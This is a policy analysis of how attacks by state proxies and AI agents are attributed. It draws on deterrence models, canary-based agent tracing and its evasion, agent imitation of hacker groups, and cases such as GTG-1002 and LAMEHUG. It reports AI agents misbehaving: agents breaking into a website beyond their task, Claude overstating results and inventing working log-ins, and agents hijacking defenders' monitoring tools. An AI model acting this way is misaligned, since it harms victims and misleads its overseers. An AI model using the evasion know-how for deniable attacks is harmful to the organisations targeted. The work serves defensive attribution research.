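The list of responses exaggerates these differences. A cadet who read about an armed attack by the Iranian army could not escalate, because nothing on the list was more severe than an armed attack on a state. To account for this, Sukin and Hedgecock compared the cadets' answers with those expected from random choice. After a cyberattack by the Iranian-sponsored group, 54% escalated, compared with 43% expected at random. After an armed attack by the same group, 9% did, compared with 29%. The list therefore doesn't fully explain the cadets' answers,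 but the 11-point excess after the cyberattack is a better guide to the size of the effect than the gap between 40.7% and 5.0%.

The results on severity are more useful for understanding denial. When the Iranian army carried out the attack, 27% of cadets wanted an armed attack on Iran. When the Iranian-sponsored group did it, only 7% wanted one, although 71% of the cadets who read that version thought the group's ties to Iran were strong. Most of them preferred to hit the group instead. Many wrote that they wanted to deter further attacks without starting a larger war. A few worried about proof, including one who wrote that "we cannot necessarily prove this" and that the United States would look "in the wrong".

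Iran denied nothing in any version of the story, so the experiment tested what happens when a state keeps its distance from an attack and can't show what a public denial adds. The participants were also cadets, who don't decide whether to bomb Iran, and a cyberattack that causes twelve casualties is unlike almost any real one. Williamson (2023), in *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?*, used three surveys of Americans about hypothetical Chinese, Russian and Iranian attacks. According to Sukin and Hedgecock, respondents blamed a sponsor less if it had used a proxy, but they were as willing to use force against proxies as against the states behind them. In both studies, the proxy absorbs some of the punishment. If B's public reacted this way to the attack on the water utility, B might target the company's staff and servers and leave A's intelligence service alone.

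### When does it stop paying to use a proxy?

A sponsor can count on this protection only if the victim insists on strong evidence of the sponsor's role. In *The Illogic of Plausible Deniability* (2022), political scientist Justin Canfil concluded from a formal model that victims who accept circumstantial evidence can push capable states to do the work themselves instead of outsourcing it.

A capable state's own hackers usually do a better job than a contractor and are easier to control. A state that outsources gives up some of that quality to make the victim less likely to find direct proof. But if the victim is willing to punish the state on the basis of motive, choice of targets and past behaviour, a proxy hides much less and still has the same drawbacks, so the state may as well use its own people.

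Some invented numbers illustrate the switch. Suppose an operation is worth 10 to a capable state if its own hackers do it and 7 if a contractor does, and that being punished reduces that value by 8. A victim that requires direct proof finds enough to punish the state 60% of the time if the state used its own hackers and 10% of the time if it used a contractor. A victim that accepts circumstantial evidence punishes the state 70% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second.

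| What the victim requires | State's own hackers | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Direct proof | 10 − 0.6 × 8 = 5.2 | 7 − 0.1 × 8 = 6.2 |
| Circumstantial evidence | 10 − 0.7 × 8 = 4.4 | 7 − 0.6 × 8 = 2.2 |

The state attacks in both rows, but it outsources the work in the first and does it itself in the second. It gains less when the victim is less demanding. A state with weak hackers, whose own operation would be worth only 5, would use the contractor in both cases, because the contractor provides skill as well as cover.

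A victim can accept circumstantial evidence without assuming that every sophisticated attack is a state's work. Canfil had warned in *Honing Cyber Attribution* that this assumption misses cases in which a state helps a private group or delegates the attack to it. A victim that needs less evidence will also punish the wrong state more often, a drawback the table leaves out.

### What happens when there are several suspects?

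Canfil's argument concerns one sponsor and one victim. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) modelled a defender facing several possible attackers. An attacker with an opportunity to strike weighs the gain against the retaliation it expects. The defender has only imperfect evidence. It benefits from retaliating against the guilty party but is harmed by retaliating against an innocent one, so it retaliates only when it is sure enough.

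The defender can make three kinds of mistake. It can miss an attack, as Iran did for more than a year while the Stuxnet worm damaged its centrifuges and its engineers suspected faulty parts. It can raise a false alarm. In 2018 the US Democratic Party reported an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database, which turned out to be a test by hackers working for its Michigan branch. Or it can blame the wrong culprit. In 1998 three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel broke into the Pentagon's networks. The Pentagon attributed the intrusions to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from.

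If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender will suspect that attacker more, and all the others less, the next time it detects an attack of uncertain origin. The others then face less risk of retaliation, so they attack more often too. Baliga and colleagues say they can "hide behind" the aggressive one. According to American officials, Russia's military intelligence deliberately hid behind North Korea when it attacked the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was already an obvious suspect because of its earlier hacks. In an extension of the model, attackers are most likely to imitate those who are already aggressive or whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute.

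Better forensics often help the defender, but they can also weaken deterrence. Deterrence improves if the defender detects more attacks and can identify the culprits as well as before. It can weaken if the additional attacks are hard to attribute. Suppose B retaliates against A whenever it is at least 75% sure that A is responsible. B detects ten attacks that look like A's work, and A carried out eight of them. B is therefore 80% sure of each and retaliates. Better sensors then reveal ten more attacks that look the same, but A carried out only five of these. A is now responsible for 13 of the 20, or 65%, so B stops retaliating for any of them.

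Better evidence can also weaken deterrence. Suppose B has 40 cases in which it is 80% sure that A was responsible, and it retaliates in all of them. It punishes A for 32 attacks that A committed and eight that it didn't. A new forensic test then divides the cases into 20 in which B is 95% sure and 20 in which it is 65% sure. If B now retaliates only in the first group, it is right 19 times and wrong once, but 13 more of A's attacks go unpunished and A has less reason to hold back.

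A defender can do better by committing in advance to a policy of retaliation. Baliga and colleagues find that the best policy is tougher in some cases but may involve less retaliation when the evidence is especially ambiguous. Their earlier paper for American policymakers, *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), recommended aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and forbearance when it is not. In the model, the defender should also reserve its extra toughness for the adversaries it can most easily deter, who may not be the most aggressive ones. These conclusions assume that attackers have a good idea of how the defender interprets evidence, but real governments often lack that knowledge.

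### What do proxies cost, and would AI agents be cheaper?

A proxy can also cause problems for its sponsor. The Cipher Brief's *The Problem with Proxies* quotes Rob Dannenberg, a former head of security at Goldman Sachs, who counted low cost and "little chance of political blowback" among the advantages of cyber proxies. Many of the cases in the previous section don't support his optimism. Wagner's fighters marched towards Moscow, and the man who set up the Leyton fire acted before his handler had approved it. i-Soon's files ended up on a public website. One of the hackers in the Yahoo case allegedly used his access to look for credit cards.

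Careful vetting doesn't prevent every leak. Edward Snowden had a security clearance and worked for a contractor of the US National Security Agency when he copied the agency's secrets and gave them to journalists in 2013. A proxy who can prove the relationship can also demand money or protection from the sponsor in exchange for silence. It is hard to know how often this happens, since a sponsor that pays has every reason to keep the payment secret.

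A sponsor can reduce the risks of using a proxy by supervising it more closely, but this requires instructions, meetings and reports, which investigators look for. Sukin and Hedgecock note that a sponsor cannot fully control a proxy and can therefore claim that it acted against the sponsor's wishes. This claim is easier to believe when the sponsor's control is weak.

Covert action can also damage a state's reputation for years. Cormac and Aldrich describe rumours in occupied Iraq that the CIA was flying in suicide bombers and had paid looters to steal hospital equipment. Even a state that stops using proxies may be accused of things it had nothing to do with.

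AI agents would plausibly reduce some of these risks, since a smaller team has fewer people who could leak, steal or blackmail. But whoever runs the agents would still know as much as before, and may be harder to replace. OpenAI's admission that its own agents hacked into websites also suggests that agents could disobey a sponsor, as contractors do.

The argument that AI agents make better proxies is still an inference from cases involving people. Sukin and Hedgecock note that scholars worry about the military use of AI to shift blame, but their experiment did not test this, and neither formal model includes AI agents. To test the argument, researchers would have to compare how often sponsors are exposed when they use large human teams and when they use small teams with AI agents. That would be difficult, because the most successful operations of both kinds would be missing from the data.

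AI agents might also change the choice that Canfil modelled. A state with weak hackers outsources partly to get skills it lacks. If a downloaded model supplied those skills, the state could keep the work inside its intelligence service, where it would have more control but be more directly involved.

### What would this mean for an AI agreement?

Widely available models add suspects. Suppose that B's investigators find a technical sign that A's operators leave in 80% of their attacks and that others leave in 20% of theirs. If only one other state could have attacked the water utility, and both were equally likely beforehand, B can be 80% sure that A did it. If capable models raise the number of other, equally likely suspects to four, B can be only 50% sure. By the logic of Baliga and colleagues, each suspect then has less to fear from attacking. Download counts may overstate the increase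 in suspects, because most people who can run a model have no reason to attack a water utility.

A bad record can cancel the effect. If A is known to attack four times as often as each of the four others, B is back to 80%. A state with such a record would gain little cover from the spread of open-weight models, and the other four could let it take the blame for their attacks, or might even plant the sign themselves.

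A has a reason to keep its promise only if B treats it better for doing so. If B blames A by default for every attack with an AI agent, B treats A much the same whether or not it keeps the promise, so A may as well take the benefits of breaking it. An agreement would give A a stronger reason to comply if it included a way for A to show that it was not involved, although that is difficult when the attacker could be anyone with a rented server.

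By Canfil's reasoning, B's willingness to act on circumstantial evidence might also persuade A to stop using the company and have its own officers run the agent. The attack would then clearly break A's promise not to use AI agents in this way, and A could no longer say the company had acted alone, but the number of attacks on B's utilities might not fall much.

Tacit collusion creates a different problem because it depends on the victim keeping quiet. B may accept a denial it knows is false if it thinks a public accusation would force it into a confrontation over one damaged water utility. That could be sensible in a crisis, but other states would never learn that A had broken its promise.

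## What evidence is lost when the model is open-weight?

The records left after an attack by an AI agent depend mainly on whose computers ran the model. An open-weight model can leave as full a record as a closed one if a company runs it for paying customers. B has difficulty when the operator runs the model itself, because no outside company then has a log of the operator's requests.

### Who keeps the records?

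A developer that runs a model on its own computers can keep each customer's account details, payment records and a dated log of every prompt and answer. The log can show what the customer's work was for. *Anthropic's 154-Page Warning Is the Best Argument Yet for Beating China*, from the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, describes one case from a report that the US developer Anthropic published in September 2026. A user spent several weeks building electronic-warfare software with Anthropic's model Claude, and midway through, the software's default scenario changed to twelve targets on Taiwan. Anthropic tied the account to Chinese research institutions, including the PLA Academy of Military Sciences.

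Account details can be false even when the prompts are genuine. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese AI laboratories had queried Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations*. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes resellers and aggregators that hide their users' details from the developer. An investigator with a warrant might therefore get a complete set of prompts but only the reseller's name, not the user's.

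Only some governments can demand these records. An American court can order an American developer to produce them, as courts did with Google in the QTFY case. But a Chinese developer answers to the Chinese authorities, so if China were the suspect, its own government would control the evidence. Taiwan's National Security Bureau has warned that Chinese AI services can identify users and collect their conversations, and that Chinese law requires the companies to give user data to the authorities (Taipei Times, 2025).

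With an open-weight model, a third party can run a copy on its own servers and sell access to it. The customer has an account with this host, so the host has the payment record and can log the prompts, while the developer may never learn that the customer exists. Selling such access is a large business. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall) cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight.

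An investigator may find it easier to get records from such a host than from the developer. A commentary in the online publication Lawfare advised governments to run models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on locally controlled servers, because the data then stays out of China. For the same reason, if A's company used a DeepSeek model through an American host, an American court could order the host to produce whatever it had kept. The court would probably get nothing if the company had used the model through DeepSeek's own service.

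An operator that runs the model on its own machines has the only copy of the prompts. Outsiders may have records of who bought the hardware, but these don't show how it was used. Renting a server, as the company in the invented case did, leaves somewhat more evidence. The rental firm in C would have a customer name, a payment and connection times, though it would not normally log prompts. If C's police copied the disk in time, they might find the prompts on it.

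| Where the model runs | Who has account and payment details | Who has prompts and logs | Who could be made to hand them over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer, though the name may be false or a reseller's | The developer | The developer, under the law of its own country |
| Third-party host | The host | The host, for as long as it keeps them | The host, under the law of its own country |
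| Operator's own machines | Nobody outside, or the rental firm if the servers are rented | The operator | The operator, if police can reach it; the rental firm, for the little it has |

Of the four steps B must prove, the loss of a log most weakens the first, that the intruder used AI. A program on the utility's computers can receive its commands from a model running elsewhere, so the victim may have no trace of the model. With a developer's log, B would be almost certain of the first step. If it were still 90% sure of each of the other three, its confidence in the whole accusation would rise from 66% to about 73%. Without the log, B might be only 60% sure of the first step, and the total would fall to about 44%. B might then be able to prove that A's company had attacked the utility but not that A had broken a promise about AI.

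The log would help less with the last two steps. A contractor doesn't need to tell the model who its customer is, and an officer who orders an attack by telephone leaves no record in the contractor's account.

### How could investigators link an agent to an account?

Even when a log exists, B has to find the right part of it. The utility can see what the agent did but not which account it used. The company running the model can see the account and its text but not the attack, and it is serving many other customers. This happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its own tests, but the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

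*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for connecting the two sides. An authorised investigator places distinctive content, called a canary, where the agent will read it and notes the time. The simplest canary is a random reference code. The agent passes the code to the model as part of a prompt, so the code enters the log of whichever company runs the model. The investigator sends the code and a narrow time window to the companies that might be involved. Each company searches its log and looks up the account behind any match.

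A long enough piece of ordinary text also works if no other customer's agent was reading it at the time. B could in principle use one of the utility's own files after the event, if B knew when the agent had opened the file and the company still had the log.

Chocron and colleagues recovered every code that reached the model when the operator did not try to evade the search. To counter operators who do try, they replaced the code with a combination of ordinary features, such as a page's purpose, layout and style. The investigator secretly picks five features from a longer list and works them into the content. A session counted as a match if the search found at least four of the five features in the hacking and web-page tests, or at least three in the conversation tests.

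| Test | Found with no evasion | Found when the operator made a general attempt at evasion | Found when the operator knew the list of features | Innocent sessions that also matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking tasks | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Evasion also made the hacking agent less effective, because the agent needed some of the information that its operator was tampering with. In separate runs that used six or seven features instead of five, the share of challenges the agent solved fell from 39% to 17% and from 31% to 9% when the operator knew the list and tried to defeat the search.

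False matches are a bigger problem for an accusation than they appear in the table. If 1,000 similar agents were using a host's service during the time window, a 3.6% error rate would produce about 36 innocent matches alongside the guilty one. A second search with newly chosen features would leave only one or two innocent accounts if its errors were independent of the first search's. They may not be, because an account that resembles the target once may resemble it again. Chocron and colleagues intend the result as a ranked list for someone to review. Their hacking test was small, with fifteen purpose-built challenges and 150 innocent sessions for measuring false matches.

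The hacking agent in these tests ran on a small open-weight model. This made no difference because the researchers had the session logs. The method also covers open-weight models on commercial hosts, because the host has the logs. It does not cover self-hosted models, because its last step is to search another company's log. If A's company runs the model on its own machines, the canary still enters a prompt, but B would have to ask the suspect to search its own logs for it.

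Chocron and colleagues exclude self-hosted agents from their method and assume that the company running the model is honest. If that company were in state A and obeyed A's intelligence service, it would be no more useful to state B than a private machine.

They defend this scope by pointing out that capable agents, including ones that criminals and spies have used, usually depend on hosted models. Running a large model privately is expensive. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that researchers at the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese open-weight model, and believed it cost too much for hackers to run. Cost is a weaker barrier for state proxies, because a state that wants deniability can pay for the hardware.

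### What would B learn from identifying the model?

If no company will search its logs, B's analysts can still try to identify the model the agent used. One possible clue is a text watermark, a statistical pattern that the software running a model adds to its output. A common design sorts the vocabulary into two groups before each word and makes the model favour one of them. Suppose each group is half the vocabulary and 140 of the 200 words in a text come from the favoured groups. An unwatermarked text would have about 100 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7, so 140 is more than five standard deviations above the expected number and almost certainly not a coincidence.

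Watermarks of this type survive light editing but not thorough rewriting. They also work less well for intrusions than for essays, because intrusions leave mostly commands and code, which give the software fewer words to choose from. The software that runs the model adds the watermark, so a developer can't rely on finding it in the output of copies that other people run.

A model fingerprint is a lasting signal in a model's parameters or internal activity, or a recognisable pattern in its answers to chosen questions. An investigator might identify a model from its fingerprint by questioning a live agent or examining the operator's seized computer. Once an attack is over, B may be unable to do either.

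Chocron and colleagues point out that both techniques can at best identify the model, which many accounts share. This is still useful when the model is closed, because B learns which company to send its request to. If the operator downloaded an open-weight model, B learns only that the operator is one of the many people who have a copy.

A model's country of origin is also weak evidence of who used it. Hall reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the American commercial models that Hugging Face tried refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so its investigators used a Chinese open-weight model. Suppose 90% of the hackers who work for A would choose a model built in A, and 70% of the other suspects would too because it is cheap and capable. If B initially thought there was a 50% chance that A was guilty, identifying the model would raise that chance only to 56%.

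### What survives wherever the model runs?

Chocron and colleagues write that agents are "not inherently more anonymous than humans", because agents use many of the same accounts, networks and communication systems. They do not claim that self-hosted agents are untraceable. In their view, ordinary investigation is good enough for individual incidents, but investigators can handle only a limited number of them.

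An agent needs machines to attack from, and a spy also needs somewhere to store what the agent steals. In June 2026, researchers at the security firm Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held victims' source code, attack scripts and the operators' logs, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026). Stolen files are particularly good evidence because a victim can match them to its own with near certainty. If the same files later turn up in a ministry, they also suggest that the ministry was a customer. An attack that only shuts off pumps may leave B with no stolen files to look for.

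Evidence of the operators' working language also survives, but it needs careful interpretation. In one case, the US company CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which a person had instructed the agent in Chinese. In another, the Russian company Kaspersky found Chinese comments in the attackers' scripts and a control server that restarted mostly in business hours, but did not link the campaign to any known group, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). A typed instruction is better evidence of a person's language than a comment in code, because the model may have written the comment. Neither identifies a government, since many Chinese speakers have no connection with the Chinese government, and an operator can write in a foreign language to mislead.

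People who use AI agents still leave evidence elsewhere by mistake. NDTV reported that one small company that sold hacking tools left thousands of screenshots of its work on a shared drive that anyone could open. The screenshots showed that at least four hacking groups were its customers, which an investigator would have struggled to learn from any model's log.

Intercepted orders and leaks like i-Soon's remain the best evidence of who commissioned an attack, wherever the model runs, but they are the hardest to obtain on demand.

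### Can an agent imitate another state's hackers?

Analysts also recognise hacking groups by their behaviour. This evidence survives in every case but may become less reliable. Analysts compare a group's habits, known as its tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), with profiles in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques and the groups that have used them. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) tested whether an AI agent could reproduce these profiles. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for skilled and patient hacking groups, many of them state-backed.

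They gave each of five agents the profile of a different group. Three were the Russian intelligence units APT28, APT29 and APT44, and the others were China's APT41 and North Korea's Lazarus Group. Each agent attacked two simulated networks, one modelled on a company and the other on two organisations in a military exercise. It faced two AI defenders in turn on each network, for a total of 20 experiments. The defender had 30 minutes to secure the network before the attack began, and the contest then ran for about five and a half hours.

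In each of the ten experiments on the company network, the attackers took over between two and twelve machines. The ten experiments on the military network ended in successful defence or stalemate, largely because that network had stronger internal barriers. The main result comes from the company network experiments, since only those gave the agents much opportunity to show a group's habits in the later stages of an attack.

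Balassone and colleagues measured precision, the share of the techniques an agent used that also appear in its assigned group's profile:

| Imitated group | Matching techniques | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 33 of 41 | 80% |
| APT28 | 32 of 45 | 71% |
| APT41 | 27 of 42 | 64% |
| APT44 | 25 of 42 | 60% |
| Lazarus Group | 21 of 38 | 55% |

Some researchers conclude that agents can imitate state hackers well enough to pass for them, and that this makes false flags easy for anyone with access to a capable model.

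The precision figures don't establish this. Many groups scan networks, guess passwords and steal log-ins, so an agent that matches one group's profile may match others too. An analyst would want to know how well the agent imitating APT28 matched APT29 or Lazarus, and how well an agent with no assigned identity would have matched APT28. If that second agent had scored 65%, the instruction to imitate APT28 would have added only six percentage points.

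Other results in the paper suggest that the agents resembled each other more than the groups they were imitating. All 20 experiments began with the same scanning and password guessing. In eight of the ten compromises, the attackers took over the defenders' monitoring tool and used it to control machines, a technique in none of the profiles. Balassone and colleagues write that the agents' footprints "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles". Agents that all look alike would still cause trouble for analysts, but they would leave B with too many suspects more often than with the wrong one.

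The experiment also left out much of the evidence analysts use. The agents wrote no custom malware, sent no successful phishing emails and did not try to remove traces. They had no history of servers, payments or earlier victims for anyone to compare. Most importantly, no human analysts took part. To find out whether the imitation works, researchers would have to give analysts a mix of real and imitated intrusions and count how often they named the wrong group.

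The experiments provide limited evidence about open-weight models because the attacker in every one was Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model. A real attack of this kind would have passed through a company that could log it. Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that using one attacker model and one agent framework may explain some of the similarity between the agents. A preliminary test with a different framework reproduced two of the five profiles within the same range of precision. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which sells AI security tools and built the framework they used, so the company has a commercial interest in the finding that older methods are failing.

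### Do Chinese models hide attackers?

Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues in *Dark models* (2026) that attacks with Chinese models are harder to trace and stop because the developers don't report criminal misuse. Lee blames this lack of reporting more than a lack of technique. By contrast, Anthropic's September report described misuse that udn Global's *Anthropic威脅報告* (2026) sorts into seven areas, including cyber operations, surveillance and fraud. Victims may first learn from such a report that they were attacked, or that the attacker used AI.

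Lee cites a July 2026 intrusion into Taiwanese government systems in which investigators could not determine which model the attackers used. He also cites TeamT5's finding that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open-source models for some of the work. These examples support his concern about visibility and volume, but they don't show that the attackers would have been easier to find if DeepSeek had published reports.

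His argument combines two problems. A Chinese developer could report misuse of its own service but chooses not to, and a change of policy could fix that. It cannot report what people do with copies they run themselves, and neither could an American developer that released an open-weight model. Dakota Cary, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, told Infosecurity Magazine that China's open-weight models are "running well beyond anyone's oversight". That description would fit a downloaded model from any country.

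The main reply to Lee is that attribution has always relied on much more evidence than the tool. The FBI traced QTFY, which wrote its own tools, without a report from any outside developer. TeamT5 named several of the groups in its findings even though it could not always tell which model they had used. CrowdStrike named a Chinese group whose agents relied partly on a model that CrowdStrike never identified.

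This reply is right about individual cases, but analysts already knew some of these groups, which makes a new attack easier to recognise. A newly formed contractor would have no record to compare against. Naming a hacking group is also easier than proving which ministry paid it. The FBI took years to assemble its case against QTFY, whereas a developer with a log could in principle have identified an account within days.

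Generous, Cook and Pruet, who work with Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, consider a much worse outcome. Their paper *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) lists a future in which "confident attribution becomes impossible" among the ways deterrence could fail. It mentions cyberattacks and slow-acting biological weapons that are hard to trace, and disinformation that hides the culprit. The paper presents this future as a possibility to plan for and gives no evidence that it has happened. The cases above give little reason to think confident attribution would become impossible.

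The growing number of intrusions is a better reason to take Lee seriously. Chocron and colleagues compare investigations with the US government's work on newly reported software flaws. Reports of flaws rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the backlog kept growing even though officials processed a record number. Investigators could fall behind in the same way. If they can solve 40 serious intrusions a year and 100 occur, a sponsor faces a 40% chance of exposure for each one. If agents raise the number of intrusions to 200, that chance falls to 20%, even though each investigation works as well as before.

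## What have AI-assisted operations since 2025 shown about tracing the sponsor?

In the main public cases since 2025, investigators have usually shown that the attackers used AI, but have had much more trouble showing whom the attackers worked for. We can compare the cases by the four things B must prove in the invented case: that the intruder used AI, who ran it, whom the operator worked for, and what the government ordered or knew.

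### GTG-1002: a closed model with a full log

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using its model Claude to break into other organisations' networks. It spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts, warning victims and contacting the authorities. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the operation to "a Chinese state-sponsored group" that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

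Anthropic could see how the group divided the work between people and Claude because Claude ran on Anthropic's service. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on hacking. It based this partly on the rate of requests, which arrived at several per second, faster than a person could manage. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes on review.

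A record like that would weaken one of A's excuses, that the agent had overstepped its instructions. It would also show that humans took part in the important decisions, so a promise of human control would not have prohibited the operation.

The agent's own notes are less reliable as evidence. Claude often overstated what it had achieved and sometimes made things up, for example by claiming to have log-ins that didn't work. An investigator who found such notes would still have to check the victim's machines before saying that anyone had broken in.

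Anthropic published much less about the sponsor. It presents the Chinese link as a finding, but its report gives no evidence for it, such as account details or network addresses. The report also does not name a Chinese agency or specify whether the hackers were officials or contractors. Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and found signs that the group had passed its access on to other teams. That suggests a sizeable organisation, but a contractor with several customers might work the same way.

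Security researchers complained that they had no technical details to check. Some also pointed out that the supposedly autonomous campaign still needed a lot of human work, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*.

Anthropic may have had good reasons not to explain how it identified the group, since the group would have learned what to change. It also shared information with the authorities, who may know more. But the public can't tell how strong the evidence for the Chinese link is. Outsiders have little evidence of their own to check it against, because the group relied overwhelmingly on freely available hacking tools. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the story, which it uses to argue that defenders need Claude.

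### LAMEHUG: an open-weight model on someone else's servers

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, found new malware in emails that government officials had received, apparently from a ministry. As the malware ran, it sent written requests to an AI model and got commands back. CERT-UA called it LAMEHUG. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*, the requests went through Hugging Face's online service to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

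CERT-UA could tell from the LAMEHUG malware itself which model and service it used, so it could prove without logs that the attackers had used AI. A state that had promised not to use AI agents could still dispute whether LAMEHUG broke that promise, because using a model to generate commands is not obviously the same as using an agent that plans its own series of actions.

CERT-UA linked the emails to APT28 "with a moderate level of confidence", as quoted in Security Affairs' *LameHug*. Western governments had long identified APT28 as a unit of the GRU, so linking the emails to the group also linked them to the Russian state. The same month, Britain linked APT28 to another hacking campaign and sanctioned 18 Russians connected to it, according to Resilience Media. Analysts could not make the same inference about a contractor that nobody had studied before. LAMEHUG is therefore better evidence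 of how analysts recognise a state's own hackers than of how they trace a proxy's sponsor.

The model was Chinese and the suspects were Russian, so anyone who relied on the model's origin to identify the sponsor would have been misled. Any account records at Hugging Face would have been a better lead, though they might have led only to a stolen account.

Not every later account kept CERT-UA's caution about attribution. The summary in MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026) attributes the malware to APT28 without giving a confidence level. A government that based an accusation on that summary would be claiming more certainty than the Ukrainian investigators did.

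### CopyCop: a model the operators ran themselves

CopyCop is a Russian network of fake news websites that publishes real articles rewritten by an AI model, alongside invented stories about Western and Ukrainian politicians. The security company Recorded Future reports in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) that the network's operators set up more than 300 websites in the first nine months of 2025. It thinks they generate the text on their own servers with a modified version of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3. It names two likely candidates, both "uncensored" versions that anyone could download.

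No outside company would have had a log of this work, so Recorded Future relied on what the operators had left in public. Some articles still contained the model's replies to its user, including one that gave January 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff. That is close to the suspected models' cutoff, although the cutoff a model reports is often wrong.

Other clues came from John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who Recorded Future believes very likely runs the websites. One of his domains had a login page for chatting with privately run models. Footage from an interview he gave to French television showed a script that used Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine. At a public event in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that Western models were biased and talked about an uncensored version of Llama.

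CopyCop may even have added to the evidence by running the model privately. Removing a model's refusals can also make it worse at following instructions. Recorded Future thinks this makes it harder for CopyCop to avoid mistakes such as publishing the model's replies.

The case against the Russian government became stronger. In May 2024 Recorded Future called CopyCop only "likely aligned with the Russian government", as quoted in the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. By September 2025 Recorded Future was naming the GRU as a supporter.

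The Washington Post and the US Treasury had already reported links between the GRU, Dougan and the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation. The GRU reportedly helped pay for Dougan's AI servers and directed the centre's work on fake videos. The newspaper drew on Russian documents obtained by a European intelligence service. Recorded Future took the funding claim from these two sources, so its report is not independent confirmation.

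If the claim is right, the best-documented sponsor in these cases used a proxy that kept its prompts on its own machines. The important evidence concerned payments and orders, as it did for QTFY. But Dougan is an unusual proxy because he gives interviews about his work, and a sponsor that cared about deniability could hire someone who doesn't.

### Taiwan: an exposed archive and an unknown model

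In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream described an intrusion into an Asian government, having found the attackers' archive of 1,395 working files online. According to *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026), the files showed that up to eight AI agents worked in parallel for about four days, compromised 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They then moved on to a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

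These files are better evidence of AI use than a victim could normally collect from its own machines. But Dream could not tell from them which model the agents used, so outsiders cannot know whether a company still has the prompts.

Dream would not name the country, but a person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that it was Taiwan. Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* cites the Chinese scripts used as further evidence. Messages connected with the hacking tool were in Simplified Chinese, which mainland China uses, while the stolen data was in Traditional Chinese, which Taiwan uses. The scripts are stronger evidence about the victim than about the attacker, since people in Singapore and Malaysia also write Simplified Chinese.

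Dream concluded that the operator worked in Chinese, but did not link the operation to a state or any known group. Some coverage went further, with CyberScoop writing of "suspected Chinese hackers" and Security Affairs calling them "China-linked" in its headline. But SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* noted that neither Taiwan nor Dream had confirmed where the attackers came from.

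Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that AI agents had got into government systems, but this doesn't fully support Dream's account because the dates differ. Codekeeper's *Taiwan Hit by AI-Assisted Cyber-Attack Targeting Government Agencies* dates the start of the attack that the ministry described to 20 July, whereas Dream placed the intrusion it reported in early July. Either one of the dates is wrong or there were two attacks.

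Dream's Amir Becker said that an operation like this used to require "a sophisticated team, a budget, and months of work". If a few people can now do the same with free software, the size of an operation is weaker evidence of a sponsor. But Dream also wrote that such a system takes careful tuning and more work than just running a model. Skilled people were therefore probably involved, but they could have been working for themselves.

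The targets don't prove state sponsorship either. A nuclear safety agency would certainly interest a foreign government, but a contractor could have stolen the data before looking for a buyer, as i-Soon allegedly did.

### Zhuhai: a Chinese user with a Chinese model

Unit 42, the research team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, also found its evidence through a mistake. A hacker had connected DeepSeek's model to agent software and was giving it orders over Telegram. While carrying out one of these orders, the agent started a file server in the wrong folder and exposed the hacker's whole workspace to the internet, including access keys, target lists and records of the agent's sessions. Unit 42 traced the hacker to the Chinese city of Zhuhai, partly through his GitHub activity, and published two of his aliases.

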